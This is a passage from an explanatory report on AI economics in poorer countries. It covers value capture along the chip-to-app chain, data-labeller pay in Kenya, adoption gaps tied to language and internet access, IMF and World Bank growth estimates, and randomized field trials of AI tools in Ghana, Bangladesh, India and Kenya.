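Suppose a company in Nairobi sells a bookkeeping app built on a foreign model. Part of each subscription may go to the app store, and part goes to the model company, which charges by the token. The model company pays a cloud company for computing or runs its own data centres. Whichever company runs the data centres has to buy chips, usually from Nvidia, which pays Taiwanese factories to make them. The Nairobi company keeps what remains after paying its staff, taxes and other bills.

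So far the chip maker Nvidia has earned the clearest profits. It made $73 billion on sales of $131 billion in its financial year to January 2025. OpenAI reportedly lost about $5 billion in 2024 on revenue of $3.7 billion, because it was spending so much on new models and on computing for its users. These figures are old for a fast-growing industry, but they show that owning a leading model doesn't guarantee a profit. When several companies offer similar models, customers can switch, which pushes prices down towards the cost of computing. Chips face less competition, so more of the customer's money goes to chip makers.

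Firms in developing countries get part of the income. The World Bank finds that these countries' exports and start-up activity are growing as the AI industry expands, but that a few firms capture much of the value. Some of these countries also mine minerals needed for chips. A local app firm benefits from cheap models, but so do its competitors. If its app does nothing that a general chatbot can't do, the model company can take its customers with the next update. The firm is in a stronger position if it has local records, a licence or a contract with a bank, which a foreign company can't easily copy.

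The World Bank writes that people who label data in low- and middle-income countries often earn at least as much as they would in traditional industries, and that the work gives jobs to women, young people and disabled workers. A January 2023 *Time* investigation described much harsher conditions in Kenya, where workers read descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could train a system to detect such text. They took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI's contracts with their employer, Sama, set an hourly rate of $12.50. Sama said that workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour, and that the $12.50 also covered managers, quality checks and other costs.

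The two accounts are less contradictory than they seem. *Time* gave the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi as $1.52 an hour, so the labelling paid roughly what other local jobs did. The comparison leaves out how distressing the work was, which several workers said had harmed their mental health. The workers' share stays small because a client can move simple labelling to any country with internet access and low wages. Pay therefore depends on what else people there could earn and hardly at all on what the data are worth. The workers are paid once, by the hour, while the company can reuse the labels in every later model. AI is also doing more of the simplest labelling, and the World Bank expects the remaining jobs to need more specialized skills.

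### What users gain from cheap tools

Profits leave out the value that users get beyond what they pay. If a shop owner would pay $10 a month for a chatbot and gets it free, she gains $10 a month that appears in no company's accounts. The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated this value in the United States by asking people how much they would want to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. The average was about $98, which came to roughly $97 billion a year for all American users in 2024. The main companies' American revenue from these tools was about $7 billion. Such answers are a rough guide to what people would do, but even if they overstated the value fivefold, users would have gained more than the companies took in.

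This report has no similar figure for poorer countries, and the same method would give a misleadingly low one, because people with little money will accept less to give up almost anything. A student who lives on $100 a month and would want $5 to stop using a chatbot values it at 5 percent of her income. An American who earns $5,000 a month and would want $98 values it at about 2 percent of income, although $98 is almost twenty times as much money.

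Farboodi and Veldkamp describe free apps as barter, in which customers trade their data for the service. They estimate that American GDP would have been 3 to 6 percent higher each year between 2003 and 2018 if it had included the value of this data. That estimate covers the whole economy, and most of it has nothing to do with chatbots. In a country that only uses foreign tools, people get a free service in exchange for data that go to a company abroad, and the national accounts record neither.

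How much people in poorer countries benefit from models built for rich markets depends on what they need. Customers in rich markets have already paid for models that can write software and explain chemistry, and a Hausa speaker who reads English can use those abilities for little or nothing. The same models give her much less help with a land dispute under local custom, because too few people who need that help could pay for developers to build it.

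## Whether people use AI less where it works worse

If chatbots help Hausa speakers less than they help English speakers, we would expect Hausa speakers to use them less. To test this, researchers have to estimate how many people in each country use AI, then separate the effect of language from the effects of income, electricity and internet access.

### How many people use AI

Microsoft publishes the broadest estimates. Its AI user share is the percentage of a country's people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product, such as a chatbot, in a given period. In the second quarter of 2026 the worldwide share was 18.8 percent, or roughly a billion people, according to the Thai news agency อินโฟเควสท์ (2026), *Microsoft เผยการใช้ Gen AI ทั่วโลกเพิ่มต่อเนื่อง*. The earlier figures in the table come from Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) and *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends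 and Insights* (2026). The Global North means wealthy industrial countries, including South Korea and Japan, and the Global South means most of Africa and Latin America and parts of Asia.

| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in points | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
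| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The divide that Microsoft describes as widening has grown in percentage points but hardly changed as a ratio. Over the whole period, the share grew by 26 percent in the North and 24 percent in the South. Because the North started with a higher share, nearly the same growth rate added more percentage points there.

The share of working-age people who use AI doesn't follow the amount of text in a country's language. The United Arab Emirates ranks first with 73.3 percent. The United States builds most of the leading models, and its main language has the most text, but it ranks 21st with 33.0 percent, as IT之家 (2026) reports in *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%*. Norway, whose language has far less text, has 49.4 percent. Being able to use AI in English, as many Norwegians can, doesn't explain this gap, because nearly all Americans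 can too. Income doesn't fully determine the ranking either. In the first quarter, South Africa's share was 23.1 percent, slightly above Japan's 22.5 percent, according to the news site IT-Online.

Microsoft estimates these figures by scaling up anonymized usage data from its own products to account for other companies' devices, mobile phones, internet access and population. The scaling matters most in poor countries, where most people go online by phone and relatively few own a Windows computer. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that coverage is limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China. The figures also don't reflect how much people use AI, so a student who asked one question counts the same as a programmer who uses it all day.

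*Making AI work*, a post on the World Bank's blog, puts the number of people who use generative AI each month at more than 3 billion, about three times what Microsoft's share implies. Adding up the users of separate services would count someone who uses three chatbots as three people, which may explain part of the difference.

Website traffic provides a measure of AI use in the poorest countries that doesn't depend on Microsoft's scaling. Low-income countries have nearly a tenth of the world's people but accounted for less than 1 percent of visits to generative AI websites in March 2024. The traffic figure comes from research by Liu and Wang, first published by the World Bank and cited by Daepp and Slaughter. Traffic counts visits rather than people, though, and it misses conversations inside apps such as WhatsApp, which may be how many people in poorer countries reach a chatbot.

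AI companies can count their own customers directly. Daepp and Slaughter summarize two 2025 studies, one by OpenAI and one by Anthropic. The OpenAI study found that rates of ChatGPT use were highest in high-income countries but had grown dramatically in poorer ones over the previous year. The Anthropic study also found considerable growth in low- and middle-income countries. Neither company offers its services in China or Russia, and neither can count use of competitors' products. People use Anthropic's Claude most for programming, so a country with many software developers will look more advanced in Anthropic's data than in OpenAI's. Company data are therefore better for following one product over time than for ranking countries.

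### How much of the gap internet access could explain

Microsoft's figures for the first quarter of 2026 allow a rough estimate of AI use among people who are online. About 90 percent of people in the North were online, compared with 66 percent in the South. Dividing the share of people who use AI by the share who are online gives about 31 AI users for every 100 people online in the North and 23 in the South. Adjusting for internet access in this way lowers the ratio between North and South from 1.79 to 1.30.

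If internet access were as common in the South as in the North, and the newcomers were as likely to use AI as people in the South who are already online, the South's share of people using AI would rise from 15.4 to about 21 percent, closing nearly half of the 12-point gap. This estimate is probably optimistic, because people who are still offline tend to be poorer and have less schooling. Microsoft also uses internet access to calculate the share, which accounts for some of the correlation between the two.

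The remaining difference could come from language, income, skills or the kinds of work people do. Microsoft reports that 70 percent of people in the North have basic digital skills, compared with 48 percent in the South. *AI Diffusion Technical Report* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a strong correlation between AI use and GDP across 147 economies. It also found enough use among people who are online in poorer countries to suggest that many more would use AI if they had access. According to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, the gap widens sharply below a GDP of about $20,000 per person. Most countries whose languages have little text are below that level, so a simple comparison can't separate the effect of language from that of income.

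### Countries whose main language has little text

Misra and colleagues tried to separate the two in the paper where they wrote that there was "no workaround" for missing text. They sorted languages into high-, mid- and low-resource groups by how much text Penedo and colleagues had collected from the web in each. They used OpenAI's GPT-5 to identify each country's dominant language from the language entries in the CIA's *World Factbook*, then gave the country that language's label. Any country whose dominant language was not on the high or middle list counted as a low-resource-language country. They then used these labels to compare AI user shares in the same 147 economies.

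In 2025 the unadjusted average share was 9.9 percent in low-resource-language countries and 21.3 percent elsewhere, up from 8.5 and 17.2 percent in 2024. Misra and colleagues then adjusted for GDP per person, access to electricity and the internet, and the age of the population.

Their main method tries to estimate how many people would use AI in a country such as Cambodia if its language had more text and nothing else about it changed. The ideal comparison would be with countries that resemble Cambodia in every other way. To approximate this, they first calculated, from the four controls, each country's probability *e* of being a low-resource-language country. Comparison countries then get a weight of

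*w* = *e* / (1 − *e*)

A rich, well-connected country with *e* = 0.02 gets a weight of about 0.02, and a poor one with *e* = 0.8 gets a weight of 4, so the poor country counts about 200 times as much. A regression on the weighted data then estimates the remaining difference, using a curve that keeps every predicted share between 0 and 100 percent.

The adjustment reduced the gap from 11.4 percentage points to 2.1 (95 percent interval 0.4 to 3.8), less than a fifth of its original size. By this estimate, if the language barrier disappeared, low-resource-language countries would still use AI little more than half as much as other countries.

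Misra and colleagues describe the gap as a shortfall of about 20 percent, which is easy to misread. The actual share in the low-resource-language countries was about 10 percent, and the estimated share without the barrier was 12.1 percent. The 2.1-point gap is 21 percent of the actual share but 17 percent of the estimated one. Daepp and Slaughter cite the result as showing that adoption is 20 percent lower than predicted, but it is 17 percent lower.

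Three other methods gave similar estimates. In the table, a positive number means that fewer people use AI in low-resource-language countries.

| Method | Gap in points | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 1.88 | −0.01 to 3.77 |
| Weighting alone | 2.32 | 0.75 to 3.89 |
| Weighting with a separate prediction of AI use | 1.69 | −0.09 to 3.48 |
| Weighted regression (main method) | 2.07 | 0.38 to 3.76 |

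Two of the four intervals include zero, though only just. Treating −0.01 as a failure and 0.38 as a success would be silly, and all four estimates are in the same direction. But they use the same countries, labels and controls, so their agreement is little evidence that those choices were right.

The number of useful comparisons is also small. Statisticians describe the loss of information from uneven weights with an effective sample size,

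(Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*²

which equals the number of countries when all the weights are the same and falls when a few countries dominate. With ten countries at a weight of 4 and ninety at 0.02, the effective sample size is about 11, although there are a hundred countries in the data. In this study it was 21.1. So the estimate rests on the equivalent of about 21 comparison countries, and an unusual result in a few of them could change it noticeably.

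The country labels are an even weaker point. Benin counts as a high-resource-language country and Côte d'Ivoire as a low-resource one, although French is the official language of both and many people in both speak African languages at home. Eswatini is in the high group and Botswana in the low one, although English is an official language in each and most people speak a southern African language. If such mistakes are random, they make the estimated gap between the groups too small. Misra and colleagues report that other ways of classifying countries gave similar or larger effects, which is consistent with this. The high-resource group also includes countries whose main language is Hindi or Bengali, in which models have been noticeably weaker than in English. Including them would also make the effect of scarce text look smaller.

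The regression doesn't control for schooling or the mix of jobs, which could bias the estimate in the other direction. The paper acknowledges that low literacy can keep many people from using AI even in countries with high-resource official languages. If low-resource-language countries have worse schools or more farm workers than other countries with the same income and internet access, the estimated language effect will include the effect of those differences. The evidence therefore doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that language "independently" drives the gap. The true effect of language could plausibly be a couple of points or close to zero.

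The study doesn't show whether the language gap is growing. The adjusted gap was 1.2 points in 2024, but a direct test estimated the change between the two years at 0.08 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 2.0. Misra and colleagues conclude that the low-resource-language countries "are not catching up". The interval is too wide to support that conclusion, since it includes changes in either direction more than half as large as the gap.

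### Which languages people use with a chatbot

Some people whose language AI serves badly can use it in English instead. Country averages don't show this switching, but conversations do. Daepp and Slaughter studied conversations with Bing Copilot, a free Microsoft chatbot, from April to September 2024. They sampled up to 250 users per country and up to 20 conversations per user, excluding people with fewer than five conversations. The sample contained 686,722 conversations by 54,841 users in 227 countries and territories.

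In Africa and Asia, the share of users who mostly wrote in English was generally larger than the share of the population who can speak it, while in Europe and the Americas it was generally smaller. Almost no one wrote in African languages. Languages were rarely used, usually less than a hundredth as much as English, unless models scored at least about 65 percent in them on MMLU-ProX, a set of hard multiple-choice questions. Models averaged 41 percent in African languages on this test. Above 65 percent, use generally rose with performance.

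We would expect this if people avoid languages in which chatbots work badly, but it might also have other causes. Regular chatbot users in a poor country are more likely than other people there to have gone to university and to speak English, so they would use more English than the population as a whole even if chatbots worked equally well in every language. Many African and Asian schools also teach in English, and pupils who get their homework in English will probably type it in English.

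The study's method may exaggerate the pattern. Because no country could supply more than 250 users, a language spoken in only one country, such as Korean, could account for at most half a percent of the sample, however good the models were. French and Spanish, in which models do well, could each include users from twenty or more countries. Arabic is stronger evidence for the pattern, since it is the main language of about twenty countries and its use was still rare. Daepp and Slaughter also used GlotLID to identify languages, and because it is weak on everyday text, it may have missed some short, informal messages in African languages.

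Daepp and Slaughter say that their study is descriptive and can't establish causes. The score of 65 is best read as the point where the curve bends in data from 2024. It doesn't show that a developer who reached that score would gain new users, and models have improved a great deal since then. The study does show that some people whose languages AI serves badly use it in English instead, which Misra and colleagues could not measure. People who can't write English don't have that option.

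People in poorer countries also used the chatbot for different things. Schooling was the most common main use in two-thirds of countries, and the share of users who mostly used it for schooling tended to be larger in poorer countries (a rank correlation of −0.64 with GDP per person). Paid work was also more often the main use in poorer countries, though the correlation was weaker (−0.38), while leisure was more often the main use in richer ones (0.69). In studies of the early internet, by contrast, disadvantaged groups used it relatively more for entertainment and less for learning or productive tasks.

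Daepp and Slaughter offer three explanations. Students may adopt AI first, in which case the mix of uses in poorer countries will change as more people start using it. People in rich countries may have moved their paid work to subscription chatbots, leaving Bing Copilot for lighter use. Or people in poorer countries may really need more help with schoolwork, perhaps because teachers and tutors are scarce. The figures describe how users divide their time, so they don't show that more pupils use AI in poor countries than in rich ones. The sorting was also rough. A language model assigned each conversation to a category, and two human reviewers doing the same job agreed only 70 percent of the time.

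### What happens when a model gets better at a language

A sudden improvement in how well AI works in one language makes a better test, and South Korea is the closest example. In the first half of 2025, its AI user share was 25.9 percent, close to the United States' 26.3 percent. By the second quarter of 2026, the share had risen to 40.6 percent in South Korea and 33.0 percent in the United States.

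Microsoft attributes much of South Korea's growth in AI use to models' improved Korean. On questions from South Korea's university entrance exam, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored 16 out of 100, GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 100. Japan shows a similar pattern. GPT-3.5 scored 20 points lower in Japanese than in English on a standard set of exam questions, and GPT-4o scored 9 points lower. On a harder set, GPT-5 did slightly better in Japanese than in English. Japan's AI user share grew by nearly 50% from the first half of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, compared with about 25% in the United States.

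Other things changed in South Korea at the same time. The government set up a national AI committee, passed an AI law and brought AI into schools and public services. GPT-4o came out in 2024, but Microsoft dates the turning point for Korean to April 2025, when it says everyone got access to the model. What was new that spring was an image generator, which Koreans used to turn photographs into pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. Some people who started using AI for the pictures kept using it for other things. The timing of GPT-5 fits the language explanation better, but that model was better at nearly everything, in every major language.

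Neither Korean nor Japanese is a low-resource language, and nearly everyone in both countries is online. Models have also improved in Hindi, Bengali and Swahili. Yet Microsoft's list of the 15 economies where AI use grew fastest between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026 includes none in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa. If better language support were enough to make use grow that fast, we would expect the list to include at least one economy from those regions.

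A likely reason is that the effects of language and internet access multiply. Suppose a better model raises the share of internet users who find AI worth using from 20 to 30 percent. The share of the whole population using AI would rise from 18 to 27 percent in a country where 90 percent of people are online, but only from 6 to 9 percent where 30 percent are. The increase is three times as large in the better-connected country. Treating language and connectivity as alternatives is therefore partly a mistake, and the average effect found by Misra and colleagues could be too high for countries where few people are online and too low for well-connected ones. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* similarly lists weak electricity, connectivity, data and skills together as limits on adoption.

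### Fast growth from a low base

AI use is growing quickly in some poorer countries with little text in their languages. Between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, the share of people using AI rose by 31 percent in Laos and 25 percent in Cambodia, compared with 20 percent in the Global North. Cambodia's rise came despite a clear disadvantage, since its main language, Khmer, is among the languages that tokenizers split into the most pieces. Mongolia, Vietnam, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan are also among the 15 countries where AI use grew fastest. Iran and Russia are on the list too, but Microsoft's data on them are poor.

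The gap between two countries can keep widening for quite a long time even when the lower share is growing faster. Thailand's share rose by 36 percent over the same period, from about 9.1 to 12.4 percent, while Britain's rose by 16 percent, from 36.4 to 42.2 percent. Thailand's share grew more than twice as fast, but it gained 3.3 percentage points while Britain's gained 5.8. If both countries kept up those rates, the gap would widen for more than a year before it started to shrink, and Thailand would need about six years in all to catch up.

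Price matters as well as language. The Chinese company DeepSeek offers a capable chatbot for free, without requiring a credit card, and Microsoft estimates that its use is two to four times as high in Africa as in other regions. Chinese companies, including Huawei, also promoted it there through partnerships with telephone companies. Better language support may have helped a little, since DeepSeek's R1 model scored about five points higher than GPT-4o on exam questions in African languages. But Microsoft attributes the difference in use mainly to price and availability, and so small a lead seems unlikely to explain so large a difference.

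## What countries gain from AI in income and public services

A Cambodian who starts using a chatbot raises Cambodia's share of AI users, even if she earns no more and her children learn no more. Researchers have tried to measure such gains in two ways. Economists who model whole economies mostly expect rich countries to gain more. Other researchers run trials that give an AI tool to some schools, clinics or farmers but not to others, and several of these trials have found large gains in poorer countries. Both findings can be true, because a tool can help its users a lot while adding little to a country's income.

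### A model of the world economy

Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, estimate how much AI could raise output over ten years in eight countries and groups of countries. They are economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), and their model starts from three quantities. Exposure is the share of workers in occupations whose tasks overlap most with what AI can do. Preparedness is an index from 0 to 1 that combines digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. Access is the availability of the chips, data and data centres that AI needs. The formula for the productivity gain in country *i* is

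gain*ᵢ* = (*Eᵢ* × *Pᵢ*) / (*E_b* × *P_b*) × *Aᵢ* × gain*_b*

where *E* is exposure, *P* is preparedness, *A* is access and *b* is a benchmark country whose gain other studies have estimated.

Exposure and preparedness multiply, so a country with half the benchmark's exposure and half its preparedness gets only a quarter of the benchmark's gain. In the part of the economy that includes schools and hospitals, exposure is 0.47 in the low-income group and 0.67 in the United States. Preparedness is about 0.35 in the low-income group and 0.77 in the United States. The low-income group's productivity gain is therefore about a third of the American one, more because of weak preparedness than low exposure.

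The model then estimates how these productivity gains would affect investment, trade and prices. The table shows how much higher output would be after ten years than it would have been without AI.

| | High estimate | Low estimate |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| Other advanced economies | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| European Union and Switzerland | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| China | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Emerging markets in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 3.2% | 1.1% |
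| Emerging markets in Asia, and Russia | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Low-income group | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| Rest of the world | 2.2% | 0.7% |

The paper's introduction gives slightly higher figures for the American gains, 5.6 and 1.9 percent. By either set of figures, the United States gains about twice as much as the low-income group.

The high and low estimates differ because economists disagree about how much work AI will take over. A simple way to estimate the productivity gain is to multiply the share of tasks that firms will find it profitable to give to AI, the share of labour costs saved on those tasks, and labour's share of all costs, which is about 57 percent. Daron Acemoglu estimates that firms will give AI 4.6 percent of tasks and save 27 percent of the labour costs on them, which gives a productivity gain of 0.7 percent over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel's estimates of 30 and 40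 percent give a gain of 6.8 percent. The IMF's figures for American productivity gains, 1.5 and 4.3 percent, lie between these. AI has improved a lot since the IMF's paper came out in April 2025, so the low estimate looks less likely now than it did then.

The figures in the table assume that access is 1 everywhere, so a firm in Senegal can get the same AI technology and data as one in California. In a second scenario, Cerutti and colleagues represent export restrictions by cutting access to 0.5 in every emerging and low-income group except China, which by assumption halves the productivity gain in those countries. Their output gains fall by about one percentage point on average, and the American gain becomes more than three times that of the low-income group. The scenario shows how much restrictions could matter, but the 0.5 is an assumed value rather than a measured one.

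The model does not treat training data separately but includes them in access, along with chips and data centres. Access is the only one of the model's three quantities whose value the economists assumed. Exposure depends only on which jobs people hold, so a clerk who works in Wolof counts as just as exposed as one who works in English, even if AI is far less useful to her. The twofold gap in the main results therefore reflects differences in jobs, infrastructure, skills and institutions, but not the effect of scarce training data. If scarce data also make AI less useful in poorer countries, the real gap will be wider than the model predicts.

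The low-income group is also less poor than its name suggests. When the paper came out, the World Bank classed all eight of its countries (Bangladesh, Cambodia, Cameroon, Côte d'Ivoire, Laos, Myanmar, Nigeria and Senegal) as lower-middle-income. Most of the world's poorest countries are in "rest of the world", for which the model uses the exposure and preparedness of those eight.

Better preparation would close only part of the gap. In a third scenario, each emerging or low-income group reaches the preparedness of its best-prepared member, which for the Asian group is Malaysia. Poorer countries gain more there than in the main results, but still much less than rich ones.

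### Jobs at risk and jobs that AI could improve

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* reaches a more hopeful conclusion, that developing economies have more to gain and less to fear from AI than rich ones. The World Bank estimates that generative AI could automate 4.5 percent of existing jobs in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 14.2 percent in high-income countries. It could make workers more productive in another 16.2 percent of jobs in the poorer group and 18.7 percent in the richer group, according to a World Bank press release (2026). So for every job AI could automate, it could make workers more productive in 3.6 others in poorer countries and 1.3 in rich ones.

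The report's foreword gives much larger shares at risk, under a tenth in developing economies and over a third in high-income ones. The figure for high-income economies is close to the share of all their jobs that are exposed to AI, including those it would improve, which may explain the discrepancy.

On these estimates, AI would neither automate nor improve nearly 80 percent of jobs in poorer countries. A market porter, for example, won't lose his job to a chatbot or earn much more because of one. In the IMF's model, this low exposure means a smaller gain, while the World Bank treats it as a smaller risk. Both are right, so the share of jobs at risk is a poor guide to which countries will benefit most.

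The estimates come from a study that scored 3,123 tasks in 436 occupations by whether AI could technically do them. An accountant's tasks get the same score in every country, regardless of the language used or how well models handle that country's tax law. So these estimates, like the IMF's model, can't measure the effect of scarce training data. The scores also leave out the cost of the software and any new jobs that AI creates.

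The World Bank's growth estimates, like its jobs estimates, favour rich countries. In its most optimistic scenario, AI raises the average growth rate that advanced economies can sustain in the 2020s from 1.2 to 3.6 percent a year, and that of emerging and developing economies from 4.1 to 4.9 percent. If those rates lasted ten years, output would be about 26 percent higher than without AI in advanced economies and 8 percent higher in the others. Poorer economies would still catch up, but more slowly, because their lead in growth would shrink from 2.9 percentage points a year to 1.3. China and India make up much of the emerging and developing group, so its average may be a poor guide to Malawi's growth.

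About two-thirds of the difference in productivity gains between richer and poorer countries comes from lower adoption of AI in poorer countries, and one-third from their having fewer jobs suited to it. If a lack of training data in some languages keeps people from using AI, that effect is part of the two-thirds, but it is not separated from the effects of price, electricity and schooling.

Some sectors can also matter more to an economy than their share of jobs suggests. In Kenya, finance, information technology and professional services provided 2 percent of jobs but 19 percent of economic growth between 2006 and 2019. In the Philippines, about 1.3 million people work in call centres and similar outsourced services, doing work that AI can increasingly do. One large freelance platform reported that the work its clients outsourced to developing countries fell by 39 percent in 2025, although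 other studies have found that AI had no effect on outsourcing or increased it.

Job advertisements suggest that the overall damage in poorer countries has been small so far. A study of 84 economies found that advertisements for the work most exposed to AI fell markedly in high-income countries after the release of ChatGPT, while the fall elsewhere was small enough to be due to chance. But in South Asia, monthly listings for the white-collar jobs that AI can most easily replace dropped by about 20 percent. Graduates there often hope to get these jobs, so a country could keep nearly all its existing jobs and still lose one of its main routes to better-paid work.

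### Why a weaker tool can bring a larger gain

The World Bank's best argument for optimism concerns what people would do without AI. The benefit of a tool depends on how much better it is than the alternative:

benefit = quality with the tool − quality without it

An AI system can work worse in a poor country than in a rich one and still help people more there, if their alternatives are worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system diagnoses a disease correctly 80 percent of the time. A patient in a rich country whose specialist is right 90 percent of the time gains nothing from it. A patient in a poor country whose only alternative is a health worker who is right 60 percent of the time gains 20 percentage points. If a lack of local data lowers the system's accuracy in her country to 70 percent, she still gains 10 points. If its accuracy falls below 60 percent, it does harm, because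 the health worker would be right more often.

United Nations guidelines recommend one agricultural adviser for every 500 to 2,000 rural people, but in Nigeria one adviser may serve 5,000 to 10,000 farmers. Without an AI system's advice, most of those farmers would have no expert advice.

According to the World Bank, AI could relieve shortages of skilled workers by letting people with less training enter an occupation, or by letting nurses take over tasks that used to need a specialist, such as screening medical images. It could also help less skilled workers catch up with more skilled ones. In one study of taxi drivers, an AI navigation system narrowed the productivity gap between the most and least skilled drivers by 14 percent.

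The argument depends on people being able to tell good advice from bad, which the health workers in Kano could barely do. We therefore expect the most reliable gains where using the answer takes little judgement, as when AI marks a sum or flags a photograph, and less reliable gains where it gives open-ended advice.

### What field trials have found

Randomly assigning who gets an AI tool gives better evidence than comparing users with non-users, because people who choose to use AI often differ from those who don't. The table lists five randomized trials that the World Bank cites.

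| Service | Participants | Main result | Local adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rori, a mathematics tutor in Ghana | About 1,000 pupils in 11 schools | Almost a year of extra learning | Set lessons and cheap delivery by phone |
| Eye screening in Bangladesh | 993 patients with diabetes | Nearly 40% more patients | None, an American system |
| Weather forecasts in Telangana, India | Farmers in 250 villages | Changes in spending and saving | Forecasts for the region |
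| PROMPTS, a health service for mothers in Kenya | Women at 40 health facilities | More knowledge and more use of care | Local health advice, partly in Swahili |
| Business adviser in Kenya | 640 small-business owners | No average effect | Delivery by WhatsApp |

Pupils used Rori for two half-hour sessions a week over eight months, in addition to their ordinary mathematics lessons. The improvement would move a pupil from the middle of the class to ahead of about 64 percent of it. This is a large effect for a service that costs about $5 per pupil to run, though a school without phones would also have to buy them. Some of the improvement may have come from the extra hour of weekly practice, because the comparison pupils had only their ordinary lessons. The researchers also assigned whole schools to use Rori or not, and there were only 11 schools, so one unusually good teacher could noticeably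 affect the result.

Rori combines scripted lessons with a large general model that runs in a data centre abroad. Its designers adapted the lessons and how pupils access them, which didn't require collecting new Ghanaian text. Mathematics may suit this approach better than most subjects because fractions are the same in Ghana as in the United States.

The eye screening trial is the clearest case of a system succeeding without adaptation. On randomly chosen days, a clinic in Bangladesh used a system that American regulators had already approved to read photographs of patients' eyes. Patients whom the system cleared didn't have to wait for the specialist, who had more time for the others. The clinic completed 1.59 patient visits per specialist hour on those days, compared with 1.14 on ordinary days. This success doesn't show that such systems work everywhere, since a similar Google system had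 trouble with the lighting in Thai clinics. The trial measured the number of patients seen, and extra examinations save sight only if patients can get treatment.

In Telangana, the forecasts gave farmers a better idea of the coming monsoon before they planted. In response, some spent up to a third more on their farms, while others ended up with as much as $560 more in net savings. These are the largest effects for particular groups of farmers, and they measure spending and savings rather than income, so they don't show that the average farmer's income rose by anything like $560.

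In a trial in Kenya, women with access to the PROMPTS service learned more about pregnancy and infant care, and sought care for themselves and their children more often. PROMPTS now answers questions with UlizaLlama, a Swahili model that its developers adapted from one of Meta's. The trial is good evidence for the service but weak evidence for the model, because it probably tested an earlier version of the service. It followed women through pregnancy and beyond, and its results appeared in February 2025, only six months after the developers announced an open release of their model in five African languages.

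The Kenyan AI business adviser used OpenAI's GPT-4 to give owners advice over WhatsApp. After about five months, their businesses were doing no better on average than those of owners who had received an ordinary business guide. But owners who were doing well at the start improved their results by 15 to 20 percent, depending on the version of the study, while those who were struggling did 8 to 10 percent worse. According to the World Bank, the struggling owners were more likely to follow generic advice that didn't suit their businesses, and the successful ones asked further questions until they got something useful.

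The people with the least expertise were worse off for using the tool, which is a serious problem for the argument from scarce expertise. Training may help. In a study of start-ups in middle- and high-income countries, learning about other firms' successful uses of AI raised adoption by 44 percent and nearly doubled revenue. But owners of new technology firms probably find such examples easier to copy than struggling shopkeepers do.

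### Farming and government services

The most impressive farming results come from weaker comparisons. In seven African countries, farmers who used an AI service called Virtual Agronomist harvested 1.4 to 1.9 times as much as neighbours who didn't. But the users chose to sign up, and the World Bank warns that they may already have been better farmers or more willing to take risks. In Ethiopia, wheat yields rose by 38 percent when more than 50,000 farmers received plot-specific fertilizer advice instead of standard recommendations. That system was closely adapted to local conditions, since advice for a particular plot requires data about its soil.

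Stronger evidence supports a phone service for farmers in the Indian state of Odisha. A randomized evaluation in 2025 found that it improved farming practices, increased harvests and reduced severe crop losses. The benefits were worth 9 to 15 times the cost. The service costs as little as 15 cents per farmer a year, compared with $30 to $35 for advice in person. It began in 2018 with ordinary phone messages and added AI later, so the result is better evidence for cheap local advice than for AI.

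Governments can also use AI on records that only they hold. Kenya's courts send some disputes to mediators, and finding one used to take up to ten days. An algorithm now suggests a mediator immediately, using court records of who is available and how their earlier cases ended. Staff assign most cases within a day. The judiciary forecasts that the share of cases mediators resolve will rise by up to 8 percent. The tool needs far less data than a language model, but no foreign company could have built it without the Kenyan records.

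Local data don't guarantee that an AI system will work well. In Bangladesh, a system that used mobile phone records to find poor households that should receive cash payments was less accurate than the usual methods. How people used their phones evidently wasn't a good enough guide to how poor they were.

### Why a successful trial may not raise national income

A rough estimate of what a tool adds to a country's output is

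share of the economy affected × share of people who use the tool × improvement for each user

If farming makes up 20 percent of an economy, 15 percent of farmers use an AI adviser, and their output rises by 10 percent, national output makes a one-time gain of 0.3 percent. The tool would be very useful to those farmers, but its effect would be too small to notice in the national accounts.

The Odisha service shows that an investment with a high return can still have a small total effect. If it costs 15 cents per farmer and returns 9 to 15 times that, each farmer gains $1.35 to $2.25 a year. For all 7 million users, the total is $9 million to $16 million a year, in a state of more than 40 million people.

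Some gains also shrink as more people use a tool. A shop with better advertising may take its new customers from the shop next door, so if every shop improves its advertising, none may sell much more. If all farmers harvest more maize, its price may fall, so buyers benefit and farmers keep less of the gain. A clinic that screens 40 percent more patients needs more surgeons, or patients will wait for treatment instead of screening. Trials also tend to have someone available to charge the phones, answer questions and fix the software, and a national programme may not have enough such people.

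Gains can also be very uneven within a country. Chinese studies have found that AI raised productivity more in large firms and in firms that were already productive. In one comparison of provinces, the effect was statistically significant only where markets, banks and digital infrastructure were well developed. The Kenyan business trial had the same pattern on a much smaller scale.

Researchers have tested few AI tools well enough to show what countries gain from them. According to the World Bank, only 0.2 percent of articles about AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care. The bank also acknowledges that it is hard to find definitive evidence that AI has brought faster growth, better jobs or better public services on a large scale.

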